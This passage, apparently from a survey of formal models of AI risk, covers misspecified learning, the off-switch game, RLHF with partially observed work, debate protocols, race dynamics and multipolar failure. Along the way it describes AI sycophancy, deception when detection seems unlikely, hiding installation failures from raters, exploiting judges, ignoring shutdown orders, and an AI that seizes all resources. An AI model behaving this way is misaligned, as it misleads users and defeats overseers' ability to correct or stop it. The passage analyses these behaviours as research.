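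### A rational agent that cannot learn the truth

Formal models can include some of what is missing. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rational agent but drops the assumption that it can understand its situation. The idea comes from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, who study how people learn from experience when the theory they use is too simple.

In the model, each action a leads to consequences with true probabilities Q(a), which the agent doesn't know. It can choose only among a limited family of theories, Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The agent is *misspecified* if the truth lies outside this family and no theory in the family comes arbitrarily close to it. After long experience, the agent settles on the theory that best fits what it has seen:

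θ* = the θ that minimizes the sum over actions of (how often it takes a) × KL(Q(a), Q_θ(a))

The KL divergence here is between the true probabilities and the theory's. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility according to θ*. An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if an agent that always takes it learns a theory under which that action is best. The agent's behaviour then produces the evidence that leads it to keep behaving the same way.

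Xu and colleagues apply this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can either agree or give an honest correction, and its goal is approval. Its theory has only one parameter, θ, the chance of approval for agreeing. The chance of approval for honesty is set to 1 − θ, so the theory can't represent a world in which users usually approve of both.

Suppose that users in fact approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 80 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval and sets θ to 0.6. It concludes that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. Because it never tries honesty, it never sees evidence against this conclusion. If it tries honesty one time in five, the best-fitting θ is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and agreeing still looks slightly better. The agent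 comes to favour honesty only if it is honest more than a quarter of the time.

The table shows what happens for different chances of approval, again with illustrative numbers.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Agent with one dial | Agent with a correct theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | honest | honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | honest or sycophantic, depending on its history | honest |
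| 0.3 | 0.4 | switches back and forth | honest |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | sycophantic | sycophantic |

An agent with a correct theory is honest whenever honesty earns more approval than agreement. The agent with one adjustable parameter might not become honest even then. It is sure to do so only if honesty wins approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time.

Xu and colleagues also offer a simpler test for misspecification, which is whether all the agent's theories get the consequences of some single action wrong. Their own sycophancy example doesn't meet this test, because the agent can correctly predict the approval for either action, but no single value of θ is right about both. The trap is therefore harder to detect than the test suggests, since an agent that always agrees predicts the approval it gets with perfect accuracy.

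The predictions were tested on six models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 families. A simulated user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model had to agree with it or correct it. The instructions told the model to maximize a user satisfaction score. Each action had a set probability of scoring 1 rather than 0. The experiment covered a ten-by-ten grid of these probabilities, with 50 rounds for each combination, and the model saw its ten most recent results. When honesty was likely to be rewarded and agreement was unlikely to be, the typical rate of sycophancy was close to zero. When the chances were reversed, the models nearly always agreed. Results varied widely when both chances were high, and the models switched most often when both were low, as the theory predicts. However, a much simpler rule, to repeat whatever earned a point and otherwise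 switch, would also produce frequent switching when rewards are rare.

In a second experiment, on deception, an honest action always earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if detected. Deception therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. The researchers used instructions to make the models overconfident, pessimistic or undecided about this risk. The overconfident models deceived almost every time even when they were nearly certain to be caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never deceived even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what a system is able to believe, for example by setting a minimum risk estimate. But since the beliefs in this experiment came from the prompt, the results may partly reflect how closely the models follow instructions.

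In both experiments, the models "learned" by reading a record of earlier rounds. Their weights never changed, so the tests don't show that training creates such traps. The theory also assumes that the agent always takes the best action given its beliefs, that its utility function is fixed and that its environment doesn't change. In the sycophancy case, that utility is the reward, which is the assumption Turner questioned. The theory can explain why an agent that wants approval flatters people when honesty would earn more, but not how the agent came to want approval or why training on insecure code would make it praise tyranny.

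### Whether greater capability will bring systems closer to the ideal

A defender of ideal-agent models can reply that today's systems are unreliable because they are limited, and that later ones will make fewer mistakes. Some evidence from Hägele and colleagues supports this. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, and tasks that are hard today may be easy for later systems. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models tested. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If more capable systems get better at checking their own work, their remaining errors should be mostly systematic, as in the ideal-agent models.

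Some evidence also counts against the reply. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as the Qwen3 models got larger, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging is often impossible outside a test, because a system that has sent an email or deleted a file can't undo that and try again.

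Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. This theoretical argument is weaker. Programs that play good chess are also a vanishingly small fraction of all possible programs, but training finds them because developers make the effort.

The results of Betley and colleagues are harder for the defender to answer. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and most common in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. Over that range, greater capability increased the rate of a failure that ideal-agent models leave out.

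Even if later systems become consistent, they may consistently pursue something other than their training reward. More computing power can reduce optimization error, and a larger network can reduce approximation error, but neither helps a system tell which of two goals its developers meant if both fit all the training examples. A more capable CoinRun agent that had only seen the coin at the right-hand end could reach that end faster and still ignore a coin placed anywhere else. More varied examples can separate the two goals, if somebody thinks to include them.

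## Models with an ideal overseer

The power-seeking theorems don't include people. Other models add an overseer, the person or process that judges, corrects or switches off an AI system. Several of these models give reassuring results, but mostly when the overseer makes no errors or makes errors that follow a convenient pattern.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot considering an action can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximize her utility but is unsure what she wants. The game is a case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework in which a robot maximizes a person's reward, which it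 cannot observe and has to infer from what she does.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always knows whether the action is good for her, she allows it when it is and stops it when it isn't. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot defers.

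Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than acting on its own or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will defer, since she will stop it only when it is wrong. The result depends on her decisions matching her interests. If acting were worth 2 on average and she pressed the off switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, so the robot would act.

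Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, and that threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that expects the action to be good will defer only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

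| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to one who errs 5% of the time | Choice with the fallible overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | defer |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | defer |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do consider fallible people, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model of human error, the chance that a person allows an action worth U to her is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 5, she misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45 per cent of the time. She therefore errs more often when less is at stake. This may not hold for the plans that matter most, because they may also be the least familiar and the hardest to judge.

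Average error rates can mislead here too, as they did with the gardener who went on holiday. Suppose the overseer judges 95 per cent of proposals perfectly but gets the other 5 per cent, all on one technical subject, exactly wrong. If the robot can't tell which proposals those are, it always defers, because deferring is worth 5.5 on average. If it can tell, it acts alone on the technical ones, where deferring would be worth −4. The overseer is then better off, provided the robot is right about both her judgement and the action.

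### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

With a fallible overseer, the robot's confidence determines whether it defers, so errors in its confidence become dangerous. Suppose the robot in the last row of the table is overconfident, and the action is actually good only 60 per cent of the time. The robot acts, which is worth 2 to the overseer on average, although deferring would have been worth 5.5.

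*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how low the tolerable error rate can be. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice never errs, asking her first is worth 40.5, because one time in ten she would refuse and avoid an average loss of 5. But if she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking, because a mistaken refusal loses her 45 on average, nine times what a correct one saves.

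Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deferring to Alice with gathering free information, which an ideal reasoner never expects to be harmful. Neth replies that deferring also means giving up the option to overrule her. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but if he defers, he will book whatever she says, including when she is wrong. Neth also doubts that AI systems will always value information. The theorem that agents should always value free information assumes that they maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Such exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can also have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead them.

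Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken, provided Rob's prior (the beliefs he starts with) is reasonable. In that case Alice loses little, since even perfect answers from her would add only 0.5. A disaster requires a bad prior as well as a fallible overseer. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to write down the right reward function, and Neth thinks writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

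Even a perfect overseer would be unable to prevent the harm from some errors in the robot's beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, and these losses average 2.5 across all games. Since no game is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she does.

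Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore does not help. The faulty robot rules out any possibility that the risky path is bad, so it treats an order to stop as a mistake. The earlier theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the order, the human can earn 0.9 per game on average, getting 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one. This works only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch functions. Carey tried to remove the incentive to avoid them by rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward made even the working robots shut down, and a carefully balanced one was fragile. Carey still prefers to rely on one small, verified component rather than a flawless prior and reward function, because an off switch is meant to work when everything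 else has failed. That seems right to me as an engineering principle, though it gives up the elegant idea that a robot would accept correction simply because it wants to help.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts a more general version of the game, developed by Garber and colleagues, in which the players may see only part of the situation. It proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to make an assistant accept correction, though the designers still have to get those functions right.

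All these models assume that the robot shares the person's objective. If a robot instead receives a reward of 10 whenever its action goes ahead, acting is worth 10 to it and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth only 6, because she would stop it 40 per cent of the time. The robot learns nothing about its own goal from her decision. The shared objective may be the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy, because training ties a system's goals only loosely to its developers' intentions.

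### An overseer who sees only part of what happens

The person in the off-switch game knows what the robot is proposing, but people who rate an AI system's work often see only some of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models reinforcement learning from human feedback under this condition. The rater forms a belief about the part she can't see and compares pieces of work by their expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to her.

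In their main example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. Suppose, with numbers added here, that an optional installation succeeds half the time. Success has a value of 6, a failure the user knows about has a value of −5, and a hidden failure has a value of −6 because it is harder to repair. A hidden failure leaves the same log as no attempt, and the user assumes a one-in-ten chance that such a log means a hidden failure.

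| Policy | True value | Value as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and report any failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any failure | 0 | 2.7 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the user's ratings favours hiding failures. It would favour honest reports only if, more than five times in six, she took a log with no reported failure to mean that a failure had been hidden.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where a system gains approval by making people overestimate its work. They call the opposite problem *overjustification*, where a system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must have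 at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

Designers could try to make the learning algorithm account for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater. Standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four tests, once by luck. The correction requires designers to know what the rater believes about what she can't see, and even then her ratings may not contain enough information. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so designers can't learn from her ratings of successful logs alone how much she minds hidden failures.

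The UK AI Security Institute drew on 25 expert interviews to map how people oversee AI systems today and what could weaken that oversight, in a report introduced under the title *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

### Debate before a limited judge

An overseer who can't check everything might get help from a second AI system. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each trained to win. They hoped honest arguments would win, because an opponent can expose a false one.

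*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and eventually the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use. If each round halves the part in dispute, twenty rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step. This reduction matters because an argument that is short in a form an AI can check may be impossibly long in a form a human can check, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

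The 2018 theorem shows that a judge with little computing power can settle much harder questions by judging a debate than she could answer alone. But it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that honest debaters often could not. A dishonest debater can use an *obfuscated argument*, which is split into so many plausible steps that neither side knows which one is wrong, even though one must be.

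Suppose, for example, that a very large number is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range from 2 to its square root into 1,024 intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of those 1,024 claims is false but can't say which, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. An honest argument can also be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it has a flaw somewhere too.

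In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, the first debater, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims. The second, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover earns points for exposing errors in the estimates. In the last round, human judgement settles the question.

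If the prover divides the range into four, the estimator can give each part a one in four chance of containing the factor. After five rounds, each interval has a one in 1,024 chance. A prover that can't locate the factor can't predict which estimates are far off, so it gains very little from the obfuscation.

This removes the need for unlimited computing power, and the estimator needs only somewhat more than the prover. An honest prover must still know the answers to all the subclaims, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. A finding supported by two-thirds of published drug trials is fairly stable because it survives if a few trials prove worthless, whereas one wrong step can ruin a long mathematical proof. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three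 of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

Instability makes the method less useful because the estimator may defeat some true arguments, but it doesn't make the method unsafe, because the estimator can still defeat false ones. Instability can also greatly increase the number of debates needed for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, and with d rounds, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. In their drug example ρ is 4, so ten rounds at that sensitivity would take roughly a million debates. If ρ were 1.5, ten rounds would take about 58.

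The protocol keeps one idealization from 2018, that human judgement in the last round is correct. Random mistakes there would weaken the training signal, but honesty would still win more often than not. Systematic mistakes are worse, because training could reward debaters for making arguments that people reliably misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems future protocols need to address.

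### How often judges are wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

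Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. After a debate, the lone judges still chose the wrong answer 42 per cent of the time. At that error rate, deferring in the first off-switch example would be worth slightly less than 2, so the robot would act. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3 per cent, enough to make deferring worthwhile again. The questions were deliberately obscure, so these figures do not show how often people make mistakes in general.

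The results for AI judges were mixed. With no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Discussion among copies of the same model could also favour the wrong side. In panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern.

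Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so they weren't under the pressure that debate is supposed to withstand. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that did train debaters. In one, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. In the other, there was less reward hacking than with ordinary training on AI feedback.

People also tend to trust a system they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, and let them talk to the model before giving a final answer. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers, which gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants who researched GPT-4's answers online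 became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges each err 20 per cent of the time independently, their majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but if they always err together, it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one AI judge made on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Three language models gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8 per cent of the time, about twice the 27.5 per cent expected from independent errors.

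## Models with many actors, and disasters entered as a number

Companies competing to build AI may take risks that none of them would take alone. Explaining why requires a model with several actors, but most such models represent the disaster as a probability without describing how it happens. Other accounts do describe a mechanism, though with very little mathematics. In them, disaster arises from the interaction between actors who each respond sensibly to the others, as depositors do in a bank run.

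### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. That AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

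Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, a team that lowers its level by 0.01 wins one more race in a hundred. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it was already winning half the time, and each of those wins now carries an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the cost cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and in general, as long as μ is less than e × n, it is

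chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skimping on safety then does less to close a gap in capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes things worse. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
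| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they "simply assume" a probability of disaster that rises as teams skimp on precautions. The model can therefore show why competition might lead teams to skimp, whatever the disaster is. It can't show which precautions work or how much they slow teams down, because it assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If a precaution also made the AI more useful, teams would adopt it even in a fierce race.

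Later models describe the race in more detail but still represent disaster as a number. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams decide in each round whether to follow safety rules, and the risk of disaster grows with the number of times the winner ignored them.

Whether danger makes racers more careful depends on how the modeller connects the danger to their choices. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if a rival's system would cause the same catastrophe, because a player then gains no safety by letting the rival go first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that continually choose a speed between a full pause and a full race. The risk depends on how far the leading AI has run ahead of safety research, and a higher risk favours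 slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, so the same two firms could settle into either. The racing equilibrium remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

The benefit of coordination in these models also depends largely on the assumed probability of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories and takes its assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed, 75 per cent, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Racing then ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent under a common rule for all three. If the assumed chance is 25 per cent, the two figures are 25 and 3.8 per cent, and the benefit of coordination falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

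### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In the simpler of the paper's two models, each year of use raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a person's yearly consumption.

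If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

At the lower risk, society should stop when people have become so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the optimal period is 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. Under a standard assumption in which extra consumption loses value faster, the optimal period is 4.5 years and the chance of extinction is 4 per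 cent.

His second model has a single risk of extinction, which society faces when it adopts the AI. Under the more cautious assumption about consumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. This insight about the choice doesn't depend on how an AI might kill everyone.

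A model with a given risk can also help with budgets. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule for spending on safety:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the justified spending is 1.8 per cent. The full model, with its baseline assumptions, gives 15.8 per cent of national income. Even half the baseline risk would justify 8.3 per cent, without counting future generations.

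Nobody can estimate the effectiveness figure for a given programme without some idea of how the disaster would happen, because research that prevents one kind of failure does nothing about another. Jones's model leaves out that mechanism, so he tries a wide range of values. He finds that spending is usually worthwhile, except when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective.

### Cowen's demand for a model

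In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on the podcast EconTalk. According to the summary in his blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who fear AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. As quoted in the forum thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he said that researchers on climate change and COVID had models that anyone could inspect and test against data. He had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world, and concluded that "there isn't a single model done".

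Taken literally, Cowen's claim was wrong, because the model by Armstrong and colleagues was already ten years old and there were theorems about power-seeking and shutdown. But none of these describes the whole process by which the world would end, so he had identified a real gap.

Some readers doubted that anyone could produce such a model. One asked what mathematical model could have shown, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths, when the two animals lived on different continents and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. Another reader built a small simulation in which alignment first improves, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By that reader's account, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not evidence.

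An alignment researcher answered with a version of the textbook exchange economy, in which people start with various goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. In this version, one of the traders is a superintelligent AI that can also kill everyone else before trading starts and take their goods. Doing so is always optimal for the AI, and no other equilibrium gives it more. For example, if the AI owns 10 of the 100 units of some good, trading can only get it goods worth as much as what it already owns, whereas killing everyone else gets it all the goods.

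The result comes almost entirely from the new option, as the researcher admits. In the model, the AI always succeeds in seizing the goods and loses nothing by doing so. Suppose instead that a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, and that its utility is the square root of what it owns. Keeping its 10 units would give it a utility of about 3.2, and owning all 100 would give it 10, so it would attack only if its chance of success were above about 32 per cent. A commenter pointed out that the model also leaves out production. Living people could make things the AI wants, and it might lose more than it gained by killing them.

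The model helps to locate disagreements. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to argue that the AI would be unable to kill everyone, would have a goal that rules out doing so, or would not maximize anything. Economists often add that powerful AI systems would keep one another in check, but the researcher expects that systems which all wanted the goods would find a way to share them.

### Multiplying probabilities

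Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplies the estimates. The steps describe the stages of a mechanism, but the probabilities are judgements, not results from a model of anyone's behaviour.

How an analyst divides the problem into steps can matter more than the probability assigned to each step. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong and each has a 70 per cent chance, its probability is about 12 per cent. The researcher Nate Soares has argued for treating catastrophe as the default, avoided only if a series of things go right. If survival requires six things to go right, each with the same 70 per cent chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 88 per cent.

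An essay entered in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy tested another structural choice. Carlsmith's calculation doesn't model when events happen, so it can't represent a solution to alignment that arrives in time to prevent the catastrophe. The essay kept Carlsmith's steps but added two other possible events, a solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and let whichever came first decide the outcome. It took probabilities and dates from a survey of people concerned with AI risk and ran the simulation thousands of times. The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

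The typical respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. About a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, but if an analyst uses only the middle dates, the solution always arrives too late. For example, suppose catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and a solution is equally likely in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The solution comes first in three of the nine combinations, even though the middle dates put catastrophe first.

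The figure of 6.7 per cent isn't necessarily better than 9.8. The author had no expertise in AI, treated alignment as something people solve all at once, and found that part of the drop came from risk shifting to other disasters, such as nuclear war or a totalitarian world government. Still, the experiment shows that a reader who argues only about the six probabilities may overlook an assumption that matters just as much.

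### Hanson and Christiano on agents

Economists already have models of what happens when someone relies on an agent whose work they can't fully observe. The economist Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate as a method of oversight, disagree about whether these models apply to AI.

Christiano expects AI to greatly speed progress on goals that are easy to measure, while goals that are hard to measure lag behind. Companies will increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces will reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. Systems that seek influence will also tend to gain it, and they will cheat on the tests people use to catch them. People will gradually lose control of society's direction. Eventually many automated systems may fail together in a way nobody can recover from.

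Hanson replies in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit a very large literature on *principal-agent problems*, in which a principal pays an agent to act for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project worth 100 succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the agent works hard and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. Hard work costs the agent 6, and the owner sees only whether the project succeeded. A bonus of 20 for success is just enough to make hard work worthwhile, because working hard then raises the agent's expected pay by 6. The owner pays 16 on average and keeps 64. An owner who could watch the agent would keep 74, and an owner who offered no bonus would keep 50. If every amount doubles, the loss from being unable to watch doubles from 10 to 20, but it is still a tenth of the project's value.

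The agent in this example already reasons perfectly, as agents in these models usually do. Hanson therefore sees no support for the idea that smarter agents make their principals worse off, let alone ruin them. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who must choose someone to manage a kingdom, and doubts that a more capable manager would leave the child worse off.

But the agent in a typical model can only shirk. It can't take the whole 100 and leave, because the modeller assumes that contracts hold. Hanson's child can rely on courts and rival advisers, but these have sometimes failed, as in 1483, when the uncle and protector of twelve-year-old Edward V of England took his throne. Christiano's story is about systems that corrupt the institutions that normally limit what an agent can take. Hanson's argument is good evidence that intelligence alone need not make delegation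 disastrous, but a literature that assumes those institutions work can't show that they would survive.

A commenter on Hanson's post cited an early experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. The experiment confirms that agents can conflict with the people they act for, which Hanson didn't deny, but it doesn't show that the conflict grows out of proportion.

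### Disasters that no single system causes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch describes a catastrophe in which no single AI system seizes power. Companies adopt AI tools for management, and those that automate most outcompete the rest. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another. Their production eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. By then, people depend on these companies and can't shut them down. If one company stops, another takes its place, so a model of any single company would leave out the cause.

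The main objection to Critch's story is that AI systems that really served their owners would warn them and help them agree on limits, so the story still depends on a failure to align individual systems. Critch's case is strongest where the owners understand the danger but can't trust their rivals to stop, as in the race models.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes sudden ruin, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. In her example, set in 2040, fake content has destroyed trust in public information, insecure household devices have become a route for attacks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, riots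 spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more connected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that a shock could be impossible to recover from, since most economies were growing again within a year or two. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact, which would help show when they reinforce one another and when they fade.

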